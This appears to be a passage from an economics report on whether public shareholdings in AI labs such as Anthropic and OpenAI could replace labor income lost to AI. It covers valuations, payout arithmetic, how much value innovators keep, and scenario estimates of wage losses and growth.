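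*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year before, and that it reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted margin of 11%. Third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than second-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz considers weak growth by Anthropic's standards. By October 31, annualized revenue was about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, Dina reports.

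At an 11% margin, Anthropic's $81 billion of annual revenue gives about $9 billion of adjusted operating profit, before tax and share-based pay. The $318 billion payout is about 36 times as much. To reach it at the table's 30% margin, Anthropic would need 13 times its current revenue, which would take 11 years of 26% annual growth. Its revenue grew far faster than that in 2026, but few companies of any size have grown 26% a year for a decade.

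The investment data firm PitchBook (2026) made a similar estimate in June over a shorter period. It calculated that the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May funding round required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at gross margins of 40% to 50%. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service.) If the higher margin goes with the lower revenue, gross profit would be about $175 billion at both ends of the range. To reach that range, revenue would have to grow roughly 50% to 60% a year from its October rate. The shares are now worth much more than in May.

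Tully reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. If that ratio keeps improving, a 30% net margin is plausible, unless competition forces prices down.

But Anthropic has also signed large contracts for computing capacity. Tully counts $630 billion of them, and Anthropic can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, and Dina, using the updated prospectus, at nearly $900 billion. Mowshowitz also reports $131 billion of cash on hand, and the listing and the private sale brought in up to $120 billion more, so the company can cover several years of these bills even if revenue is lower than expected.

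Fixed costs of this size make profits very sensitive to sales. Suppose a lab has $100 billion in revenue and pays $50 billion for computing it can't cancel and $30 billion for everything else, leaving $20 billion in profit. If revenue falls 20% and costs stay the same, the whole profit disappears. A public stake would carry this risk like any other share.

Anthropic might also pay shareholders little even if it is profitable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026) reports that the company doesn't plan to pay dividends soon. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance its owners' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A single special share gives the seven cofounders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and an independent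 trust can elect most of the board. A government fund holding ordinary shares couldn't force a dividend, even if every other ordinary shareholder joined it.

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion and a 10% discount rate, the same formula gives a first payout of $155 billion, which would provide $23 a year per resident from a 5% stake. Dina reports that OpenAI is raising another $30 billion, likely in its last private round before its own listing. If both labs met the expectations implied by their valuations, their combined first payout would be $472 billion, or 1.5% of 2025 GDP.

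### Does compounding solve the problem?

Buyers of a lab's shares already pay for the growth they expect. This is a difficulty for supporters of public stakes, who often reply that a small holding will grow, and for Diamandis, who prefers shares to cash for that reason. Varun Datta, founder of the investment firm Truth Ventures, told Reuters that Anthropic could become exceptionally successful, but that "much of that success is already reflected in the price", as Dina reports.

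At a 10% discount rate, the formula implies that Anthropic's market value must rise from $1.75 trillion to $4.54 trillion in ten years just to give its owners an ordinary return. If it does, $256 per person in Anthropic shares will have grown only as much as $256 in any other investment with the same risk and return. The shares will earn more than that only if Anthropic does better than investors now expect, and less if it does worse.

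A fund also can't pay out the returns it reinvests. Suppose its shares return 9% a year. It can pay out all 9% and stay the same size, pay out 5% and grow 4%, or pay out nothing and grow 9%. An advocate who says a stake will both grow 9% a year and pay a yearly dividend has counted some of the money twice.

Waiting still helps, because investments have tended to grow faster than wages. An untouched stake growing at 9% a year multiplies by 5.6 in 20 years, while labor income growing at 4% a year multiplies by 2.2. The stake's value relative to labor income therefore rises by a factor of about 2.6.

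A 5% stake in Anthropic would replace very little labor income. The stake starts at $256 per resident, or 0.6% of the $46,000 of compensation per resident in 2025. After 20 years, it would be worth about $1,430 per resident, or 1.4% of compensation at that time. If the fund then began paying out 5% a year, each person would get about $72 a year, while compensation would average $101,000 per resident. The fund would pay nothing during those 20 years, even to people who lost their jobs.

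At those rates, it would take about 125 years for the 5% payout to equal 10% of labor income. Waiting raises the payout more if the fund starts out large. The $7 trillion fund in the Sanders bill could pay 2.2% of labor income right away or, if left untouched, 5.7% after 20 years and 10% after about 32.

A 9% return for that long may also be too much to expect. Without dividends, the whole return must come from a rising value, so Anthropic would have to grow from 5.7% of GDP to 14.5% in 20 years. That is possible, since Apple, worth $5.1 trillion when Anthropic listed, is already about that large relative to GDP. But no company can outgrow GDP forever. During the debate over investing Social Security money in shares, Dean Baker, Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman argued in *Asset Returns and Economic Growth* (2005) that if the economy grew more slowly, the stock market as a whole would probably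 return less than it had in the past. A forecast of slow growth and high returns therefore needed a good explanation, they argued.

### A stake as insurance against falling wages

A better argument for AI shares in particular is that a public stake would pay most when people need it, if the futures in which the labs earn most are also those in which wages fall. The $1.75 trillion is an average over many possible futures. Investors might see a good chance of almost nothing in 2037 and a small chance of several trillion, rather than exactly $318 billion.

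The table gives invented probabilities that average out to Anthropic's market value, using the 10% discount rate and the same ten-year wait.

| Future | Chance | Value today of Anthropic's payouts | First payout | 5% stake, per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Anthropic does well and wages keep growing | 40% | $1.5 trillion | $272 billion | $40 |
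| AI takes over much human work | 10% | $11.5 trillion | $2.09 trillion | $305 |

The average payment is still $46, but in the future where workers lose most, it is $305, more than six times as much. An ordinary fund invested in government bonds would pay about the same in all three futures.

A 5% stake in Anthropic would still replace little of the lost labor income. Suppose that in the last future labor income is a fifth lower than it would have been. If compensation per resident would otherwise have grown 4% a year to about $71,000, the average loss would be $14,200 per resident. The 5% stake would pay each resident $305, about 2% of that loss, and a 50% stake would pay $3,050, about 21%. The argument therefore strongly supports holding shares in AI companies rather than other assets, but it gives much weaker support for a stake as small as 5%.

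Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argues in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025) that AI stocks may trade at high valuations partly because they would pay off if very rapid AI progress devastated the typical investor. Investors will pay more for a stock that protects them from disaster and accept a lower average return, as people do with home insurance.

If Chen is right, the discount rate for these shares should be low, and Anthropic's market value implies smaller future profits than the table suggests. At a 5% rate, $1.75 trillion implies a first payout of $57 billion. The shares might still be a good deal for the public as insurance, because their price depends on what investors will pay for protection, and workers with no savings can't bid for them however much they would help. A public stake would give those workers that protection.

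*AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, argues that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise if people expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. A standard formula sets the real rate equal to people's impatience plus the product of expected growth and a number that measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. With impatience of 1% and that number set to 1, the rate is 3% if expected growth is 2%, and 11% if it is 10%. The paper concludes from the low long-term rates of the time that markets didn't expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

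By their argument, investors would discount payouts in a fast-growing future at a high rate, so those payouts would add less to today's share price than their size suggests. A modest price could then be consistent with enormous profits in that future. Faster growth in the labs' profits would partly offset the high discount rate, since the formula depends on the gap between r and g.

AI shares insure the public against lost wages only if lab profits rise when wages fall. Competition could pass the gains on to customers, or the public might own no shares in the winning lab. A government facing mass unemployment might tax or take over the labs, in which case the public would collect through the state and the shares would matter less. Workers could also lose income in a recession caused by an AI crash, when AI shares would pay nothing.

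### If the price is too high

Baker, who warned in 2002 that American house prices were a bubble, has since called AI stocks a bubble too. ABC News reports that some investors in Anthropic's listing also feared a bubble. According to Dina, bankers had already lowered their guidance from close to $2 trillion to about $1.4 trillion in the six weeks before the price range came out. If those fears were justified, the payouts in the tables are too high, because the formula counts any overpricing as future profits.

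Investors can overpay for a company even when its technology succeeds. Cisco, which makes computer networking equipment, was one of the most valuable companies in the world at the peak of the internet boom in March 2000. The internet went on to transform the economy, and Cisco's yearly profits almost quadrupled, but its share price didn't pass the 2000 peak until December 2025.

Ricardo Caballero, Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour showed in *Speculative Growth* (2006) how very high valuations can be partly self-fulfilling. High share prices make it cheap for companies to raise money and invest. The investment speeds up growth, and growth increases the supply of funds available to invest, which helps keep prices high. But the same economy could settle into low prices, little investment and slow growth. If investors lose confidence that the funds will keep coming, it can fall from the first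 state into the second without any bad news about the technology.

In the current AI boom, high share prices are helping to fund investment, which is the first half of this mechanism. Anthropic raised about $120 billion in November by issuing around 8% of its fully diluted shares, and will spend much of the money on computing. At half the share price, it would have had to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount, and it might have built less. The second half depends on AI raising incomes and savings quickly enough to support today's prices, which is uncertain.

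Some of the largest companies have already lost value. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025 but was $3.6 trillion when Anthropic listed. Under the Sanders bill's 50% stake and 5% payout, a $1.4 trillion fall would cut each resident's check by about $100 a year.

If AI shares cost more than their future payouts justify, the public gains if the government sells early, ideally to the most optimistic investors. But if the shares are valuable as insurance, selling early leaves the public without cover in the future that worries people most. A fund could compromise by selling part of its AI stake and buying other assets, which would give up some protection in exchange for a smaller loss if prices crash.

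### Dilution and selling a large stake

A stake also becomes a smaller percentage of the company as the company issues new shares. This dilution doesn't necessarily cost the public money. If the public owns 5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, its stake is worth $75 billion. If the company sells 10% more shares at the market price, it receives $150 billion in cash and is worth $1.65 trillion. The public now owns about 4.55% of it, which is still worth $75 billion.

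The public loses when a company issues shares for less than they are worth. Paying employees in shares is a cost like salaries, although Anthropic's adjusted operating profit excludes it. If this pay increased the share count 2% a year, a 5% stake would fall to 4.1% after ten years. The $318 billion payout would then have to be about $387 billion for today's shareholders to get their 10% a year, because employees would receive the rest through their new shares.

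The starting share count matters for the same reason. A law that gave the public 5% of Anthropic's 13.4 billion existing shares would give it 3.7% of the 18.0 billion fully diluted shares. Anthropic's fund uses the fully diluted count, and the Sanders bill solves the problem with matching shares instead.

Selling the stake could also raise less than its market value, because market value multiplies every share by a price that buyers paid for only some of them. Anthropic sold about 6% of its fully diluted shares in the listing, and the price could easily have been lower if it had tried to sell them all. A small fund can ignore this problem. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, for example, could sell 5% of its shares each year, or 42 million, without much effect on the price.

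Without dividends, the $7 trillion Sanders fund would have to sell $350 billion of shares a year to make its payments, nearly four times what investors paid in Anthropic's listing, the largest ever. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, a 2021 paper by Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, estimates that each dollar investors take out of the stock market lowers its total value by about $5. On that estimate, if recipients spent everything they received, the first year of payments would reduce the value of American stocks by about $1.75 trillion, and AI stocks would probably account for much of the loss. If recipients put some of the money back into shares, prices would fall less, but the payments would replace less of their lost wages.

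## How much of the value that AI creates do the labs keep?

A lab can displace a lot of work and still earn little from it. Customers pay the lab only part of what they save on wages, and the lab spends much of that payment on computing. Share prices in late 2026 nonetheless imply that the labs will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, though past innovators have rarely kept much of the value they created.

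### What past innovators kept

The standard estimate comes from Yale economist William Nordhaus, who calculated in 2004 that innovators in American business outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations since the Second World War. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper by the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that he reasoned from prices and profits. When an innovation makes a product cheaper to produce, either the price falls or the producer keeps the difference. Productivity had grown for decades, yet companies earned an average of only 5.9% a year after tax on their capital, about what the capital cost them, so most of the savings must have gone to customers.

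Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep 7% of the benefit in an innovation's first year. That share then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire, competitors copy the idea and better products replace it, while society goes on benefiting. Discounting future years at about 9% turns these two estimates into his result:

7% × 9% ÷ (9% + 20%) = 2.2%

The share that innovators keep varies widely around the 2.2% average. A drug company with a strong patent keeps far more, and the inventor of a better weather forecasting method that anyone can use earns almost nothing.

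Nordhaus applied the estimate to the dot-com boom. He considered a case in which productivity growth in computers, software and telecommunications jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If the companies had kept 90% of the extra value, their shares should have gained about $6 trillion, close to their actual gain between 1995 and 2000. If they had kept only the share that innovators had kept in the past, the gain should have been $400 billion. He suggested that investors had overestimated how much of the internet's value its builders could keep.

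Newer work gives higher figures. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) estimates that society's return on research spending is 2.62 times the return to the firm that pays for it, or 6.24 times when measured in welfare instead of output. So the firm's return is 38% or 16% of society's. These figures don't contradict Nordhaus's, because a firm's return on its research includes sales it takes from rivals, which are no gain to society.

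AI models lose their advantage much faster than Nordhaus's 20% a year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A new frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks and fell 96% in a year, and newer models from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share.

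A lab also carries data and know-how into its next model. This advantage shrinks more slowly, at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year, so 40% to 50% of it is gone after twelve months. If the rate in Nordhaus's formula were 0.6 instead of 0.2, a lab that kept half the benefit of an advance in the first year would keep 6.5% of the total benefit.

OpenRouter's data probably exaggerate the problem, because its customers can switch models most easily. Large companies that have built a model into their systems switch more slowly. Zhang and colleagues also found that the extra revenue a lab gained from a lead didn't measurably fade within a year. The market was growing about twelvefold a year, so a typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, despite having a far smaller market share.

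### Following one displaced dollar

Suppose employers use AI to replace work for which they had paid $1 trillion a year, roughly the compensation of 10 million workers. As an illustration, assume that the AI service costs them 25% of that pay, that the lab keeps 30% of its revenue as profit and distributes all of it, and that the public owns half the lab:

$1 trillion × 25% = $250 billion of revenue

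$250 billion × 30% = $75 billion of profit

$75 billion × 50% = $37.5 billion for the public

The public gets back about $37.5 billion, or $110 per resident, which is less than 4% of the lost pay. A 5% stake in the lab returns a tenth as much, $3.75 billion. Employers save $750 billion, ten times the lab's $75 billion profit.

### What the evidence says about prices and margins

For work that AI does well, 25% of the wage is probably too high. In data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the computing for software tasks that a frontier model completed successfully cost roughly 3% of what a person would have cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality of AI also drops about 70% a year, mainly because new models offer better value. At that pace, a service that costs 25% of a wage today would cost 0.7% of that wage in three years.

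*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) explains why customers might spend little on AI agents relative to the value they get. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, observes that an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. A company's first dollars of spending therefore add a lot of value, and further dollars add little. A company will keep spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar of value. If 10% more spending at that point adds 2% more value, then a tenth of the spending equals a fiftieth of the value, so total spending is 20% of the value.

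Agents can cost more than people on harder work. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a program that people had already optimized heavily, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that people could do this for roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. Depending on the model, agents were cheaper than people only for the first $0 to $3,300 of spending. A lab can charge closer to a full wage for such work, but it has a smaller cost advantage to profit from.

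Labs can keep a small share of the value AI creates and still justify high valuations if AI is valuable enough. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much of the world's AI spending OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify their valuations of spring 2026. If customers spend $5 trillion a year by 2036, the two labs need 15% of it under favorable assumptions and 56% under stricter ones. If the favorable case holds and spending is a fifth of AI's value, as in Cunningham's arithmetic above, the labs' free cash flow would be about 1% of the value AI creates. That is less than Nordhaus's 2.2%, but investors would still have paid a fair price.

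The illustration's 30% margin for the lab is higher than what Anthropic earns now. Sacra, which researches technology companies, reports that Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That left 42 cents of each dollar of revenue for other costs and profit, down from 52 cents a quarter earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, after other costs, including share-based pay, the company had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Some of Anthropic's spending pays for future models, so a mature lab might do better. Peterson uses cash margins of 25% and 40% for the labs in ten years.

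The table shows the same $1 trillion of displaced pay under three sets of assumptions. In the last, a lab has enough market power to charge three-quarters of the wage.

| Case | Price as share of pay | Lab's margin | Lab's profit | 50% stake | 5% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap software tasks | 3% | 25% | $7.5 billion | $3.75 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Illustration above | 25% | 30% | $75 billion | $37.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
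| Strong market power | 75% | 40% | $300 billion | $150 billion | $15 billion |

Labs also earn money from work that nobody was paid to do before, such as analyzing records that a company would otherwise have ignored. The ratio of their total profits to the pay that workers lose could therefore be higher than in any of these rows.

### What could a lab charge without rivals?

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys all its AI from one foreign company. In one sector of the country's economy, people do all the work, and each extra worker adds less than the one before. In the other, many firms sell slightly different products and can adopt an AI system that replaces all their unskilled workers. The AI company can charge a usage fee for each unit produced and an access fee for each firm. Anthropic does something similar, earning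 most of its revenue from use of its models and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

A firm will adopt AI only if going back to human workers would cost more. If there is no access fee and the firm needs the same skilled labor either way, the condition is:

usage fee ≤ hours of unskilled work per unit × unskilled wage

An AI company can charge a firm no more than the firm would pay people to do the same work, at the wage workers would accept after other firms have adopted AI. That wage is lower than before because displaced workers have moved into the other sector and pushed down pay there. If a unit of output takes one hour of work and the hourly wage falls from $30 to $20 after AI arrives, displacing workers has lowered the AI company's maximum price from $30 to $20 per unit.

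An access fee lowers the limit further, because a firm that uses people doesn't pay it:

usage fee ≤ m × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)) − skilled labor cost

Here m is the cost per unit without AI, F is the firm's other fixed costs, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. Suppose a unit costs $50 without AI, including $30 for skilled labor, and σ is 5. The AI company can charge at most $20 for usage if there is no access fee, and at most $12 if the access fee equals the firm's other fixed costs.

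Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically sets its fees so high that firms gain almost nothing by adopting AI. If regulators cap one of its two fees, the monopolist raises the other. It charges less only when higher fees would reduce the country's income enough to hurt the monopolist's own sales.

Both fees leave the country. National income includes wages but excludes the AI company's earnings, so it can fall even though production has become more efficient. High fees also raise prices and reduce the number of firms. They don't bring back the lost jobs, because each firm either uses AI or doesn't, and a slightly higher fee won't change its decision. Displaced workers can end up with both lower wages and higher prices.

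Athey and Scott Morton suggest that the model also roughly fits a country whose own AI companies don't share their profits widely. A public stake in those companies would return part of the fees to the country's residents. A country whose AI comes from abroad would benefit only if it owned shares in the foreign companies. Where the lab charges high prices, residents would partly be paying for their own dividend.

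Nobody has the records needed to measure how the savings from AI agents are split between customers and suppliers. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), which studies countries that buy AI agents from abroad, lists what statisticians would need for each sector: the tasks agents completed, the prices actually paid, the cost of local workers who could have done them, and the foreign suppliers' costs.

### Who gets the rest?

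The companies that use AI get much of the value first. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) draws on interviews about 51 business projects that Graylin studied with two Stanford coauthors. The median productivity gain was 71% when agents worked alone and passed only difficult cases to people, compared with 30% when a person had to approve the work. The labs that supplied the models didn't receive those gains. The sample contains only successful projects, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

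Competition then passes part of the savings on to consumers. In Graylin's example, if bakeries can make ten times as much bread at the same total cost, a $4 loaf falls toward 40 cents. Displaced workers benefit too, but those who have lost most of their income save less than people who kept their jobs, because they have less to spend.

AI labs pay their suppliers before they make a profit. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of the accounts, reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025, and that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers. Microsoft in turn pays chipmakers. Cloud companies also charge labs for finding customers. Peterson reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which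 kept about 16% of those sales.

Competing labs take some of the value and force prices down on the rest. Peterson cites figures from Vercel, whose platform routes developers' requests to many models. By July 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 29% of the platform's volume, and many of the best are Chinese. The amount of text OpenAI processed on the platform nearly doubled between June and July, but its sales there, at list prices, rose only about 15%. A public stake in every American lab would protect the public when customers move from one American lab to another, but not when the price of AI falls or customers switch to a Chinese model running on their own computers.

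South Korea's AI profits come largely from chips. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make memory for AI data centers, and their market values had climbed to around a trillion dollars by May 2026. That month, Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed a "citizen dividend" from the AI industry's excess profits. Kim hoped that South Korea would be the first country to return such profits to its people, according to *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Share prices in Seoul fell by as much as 5% after the proposal, the site reported, and officials quickly denied planning a windfall tax on companies.

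South Korea also has fewer people to pay. If the two chipmakers were worth $2 trillion together, a 5% stake would be worth about $1,900 for each of the country's 52 million residents, compared with $125 per American for 5% of OpenAI. As with Nvidia's shares, the payments would still depend on the labs buying chips.

### Could AI labs keep more than earlier innovators?

Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, where a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. On OpenRouter, the ten best-selling models took 88% of paid revenue in a typical week. Peterson points out that running an open-weight model still takes computing power and expertise, and that the companies giving models away might stop once they catch up with the leaders. If only one or two suppliers were left, prices could rise toward the limit in Athey and Scott Morton's model.

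The marketplace data leave out the leading labs' unreleased models, which are stronger than the ones they sell. OpenAI's stated goals include an automated AI researcher, and Anthropic's models already write a large part of its code. If a lab could use an unreleased model to build the next one faster than its rivals, its lead might grow instead of shrinking by 40% to 50% a year. Nordhaus's method would then be a poor guide, since his 2.2% depends on competitors catching up.

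Labs can also sell finished work or own the businesses that do it. OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings in 2025 and announced in May 2026 that it would control a separate company that installs AI for customers. Its chief financial officer has proposed charging for results in scientific work. Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology company. A lab that replaced an accounting firm could collect the firm's fees instead of a few cents for each document its model read.

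But a lab that takes over the firm's income also takes over its costs, including staff and legal liability, so its margin would probably fall. Services would also have to grow enormously to justify the labs' valuations. Accenture, one of the largest consulting companies, generated $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 fiscal year, while under Peterson's stricter assumptions OpenAI would have to generate $330 billion a year by 2036.

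Ownership matters more than technical contribution in determining who profits from a discovery. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. The robot maker Figure decided to develop its own models because OpenAI's work was too general for its robots. Companies that control a factory, a laboratory or a customer list can use AI and keep much of the gain.

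## How much labor income is at risk, and does growth make up for it?

Estimates of what AI will cost workers range from nothing to several trillion dollars a year, and much of the spread comes from economists measuring different things. Some measure exposure, which is the pay for tasks that AI could do. Others measure lost pay, which is what workers would have earned without AI minus what they earn with it. Others measure the fall in labor's share of income, which can happen even if every worker's pay rises.

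A lawyer who earns $200,000 and spends half the week on work that AI could do has $100,000 of exposed pay. If the lawyer uses AI to handle twice as many contracts and keeps the same salary, she loses no income, although the firm's revenue rises and the labor share falls. If the firm lets her go and she finds another job at $170,000, she loses $30,000 a year.

### Pay for work that AI could do

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, measures exposure by how people already use AI. Exposure averages 22% in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), 1% in all others, and 14% overall. The paper counts labor income as 60% of GDP, a broader measure than employee compensation. That was $18.5 trillion in 2025, so about $2.6 trillion a year is exposed. The exposure measure is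 conservative because it uses data from late 2025 and gives half weight to tasks in which AI only assists.

For 2030, the paper considers exposure of 20%, 30% and 50%, or $3.7 trillion, $5.6 trillion and $9.3 trillion of labor income in the 2025 economy. But it estimates that firms now use AI for only about a tenth of the exposed work, or 1.4% of all tasks, for which workers earn about $260 billion. In much of that work, AI helps people who keep their jobs.

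*If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), from the research organization RAND, instead forecasts that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. At average compensation, those hours cost $1.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion a year. The actual figure would be higher because RAND expects lawyers, analysts, software developers and other well-paid workers to lose the most.

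How much of that pay workers would lose depends on whether they find other jobs. Research cited by Korinek and colleagues found that, in the past, displaced workers who found new jobs earned 10% to 20% less. If every displaced worker in RAND's forecast found a new job with a pay cut of that size, they would lose $160 billion to $470 billion a year in total. If none found work, they would lose the full $1.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion.

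### What AI has done to pay so far

Korinek and colleagues call AI's effects on the labor market so far "relatively muted", though measured use of AI has grown fast and the evidence on starting pay in exposed occupations is mixed. They say the muted effects could mean either that AI's impact will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a large change.

Job postings have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but that doesn't prove AI caused the fall. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Millet found that the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they think rising interest rates explain the timing better than AI does. Frank and colleagues found much the same. A working paper summarized in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, finds that AI is changing who gets hired without reducing employment.

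A change in who gets hired can still reduce workers' income without causing layoffs. Reason (2026) describes a future in which 4 million to 5 million younger people start in lower-skill jobs at lower wages, or don't start work at all. If each earned $20,000 a year less than they otherwise would, together they would lose $80 billion to $100 billion a year, about 0.6% of compensation, which would be hard to detect in national statistics.

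### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a large collection of tasks, each done many times. AI first becomes able to do a task, and firms then use it some fraction of the times the task is done. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50% of tasks by 2030 and firms use it for those tasks 60% of the time, so it affects 30% of all work, equal to about half of the work that cognitive workers did in 2025.

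AI either does the work alone or assists a person. The paper assumes that it works alone in 50% of cases in the modest scenario, 75% in the substantial one and 90% in the extreme one. One new human task appears for every two that AI automates in the modest scenario, and one for every four in the substantial scenario. In the extreme scenario, no new tasks appear, and AI more than doubles productivity on the work it does or assists with.

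Each dollar figure in the table is the paper's percentage for 2030 applied to the 2025 economy. The figures for cognitive occupations assume that workers in those occupations now earn roughly $12 trillion a year, an amount inferred from the paper's percentages.

| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% ($0.5 trillion) | +8.3% ($2.6 trillion) | +32.4% ($10.0 trillion) |
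| GDP growth that year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% ($0.1 trillion) | +1.4% ($0.3 trillion) | +0.5% ($0.1 trillion) |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | −0.3% ($0.04 trillion) | −4.6% ($0.5 trillion) | −31.0% ($3.7 trillion) |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

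In the extreme scenario, the measures differ widely. AI reaches work that now pays $5.6 trillion. The labor share falls by 14.8 percentage points, which is $6.1 trillion of the larger GDP. Cognitive workers lose $3.7 trillion, more than ten times what the Sanders fund could pay out each year. But electricians, construction workers and others outside the cognitive occupations gain slightly more than that, so total labor income doesn't fall. Their work becomes scarce relative to everything AI can produce, and their wages rise 34% above the path without AI.

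Average wages depend on a contest between productivity and the price of capital. To a first approximation, in the paper's model:

change in average wage ≈ share of work AI reaches × productivity gain − (capital share ÷ labor share) × rise in the cost of capital

In the substantial scenario, AI reaches 12% of work and raises productivity there by 57% (0.45 on a logarithmic scale), which would add 5.4% to wages. But AI needs more machines, and the rush to build them raises the cost of using capital by about 4.3%. Multiplied by 40 ÷ 60, that increase reduces the wage gain by 2.9 percentage points, to roughly 2.5%. This is close to the 2.1% in the full simulation, which also allows for slow hiring.

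The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, but its survey of 10,980 American adults suggests that the public expects something close to the substantial scenario. With the survey answers as inputs, the model's median outcome is GDP 8.6% above the path without AI by 2030 and a 4.2% fall in cognitive employment. The model leaves out some factors that could worsen the outcome, including robots that do physical work and the drop in spending when many people lose their jobs at once.

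### Four scenarios for the federal budget

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) look 30 years ahead instead of four. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's official projections and add faster growth in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital. They too assign no probabilities.

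| Scenario | GDP after 30 years, compared with the projection | Fewer workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | +16% | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| 2. Inequality rises | +16% | None | The richest fifth |
| 3. Jobs are lost and new ones emerge | +16% | 2% | The richest fifth |
| 4. Capital wins | +35% | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

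The 2% in the third scenario is about 3 million people at any one time, whose jobs would pay about $300 billion a year at today's average compensation. The 6% in the fourth scenario is about 10 million people, whose jobs would pay about $1 trillion a year. Total labor income doesn't fall in the third scenario, because the people still working supply more labor and earn more.

Labor income does fall in the fourth scenario. People who keep their jobs earn what they would have earned anyway, and the 6% who drop out earn nothing. If the labor share starts at 60%, it ends at about 42%, so labor and capital nearly swap shares of income, as the paper notes.

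*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026), a Richmond Fed working paper, models a larger loss of jobs. In the model, AI learns from workers and replaces them if they and their employer can't agree on new terms. Productivity triples and employment falls 23%, with half of the drop coming within five years. At 2025 pay, 23% of compensation is $3.6 trillion a year. But if 77% as many people each produce three times as much, the economy is 2.3 times as large, and the remaining workers could earn far more than they do now.

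### Tabarrok's argument that growth can make up for it

The economist Alex Tabarrok turned that possibility into a general calculation in September 2026 in his paper *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, which Marginal Revolution summarizes under the same title. Labor income is GDP multiplied by the labor share, so workers can earn just as much from a smaller share of a much larger economy.

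Suppose that without AI, GDP per person grows 2% a year after inflation and labor receives 60% of it. If AI raises growth to g, the share at which labor income after ten years is the same as without AI is:

break-even share = 60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))^10

At 5% annual growth, the economy grows to 1.629 times its current size in ten years, compared with 1.219 times at 2%. Because it is 34% larger than it would have been at 2%, labor's share of income can fall from 60% to 44.9% (60% ÷ 1.336) before workers as a group earn less than they would have. At 10% growth, the economy grows to 2.594 times its current size, more than twice what it would have reached at 2%, and the break-even share is 28.2%.

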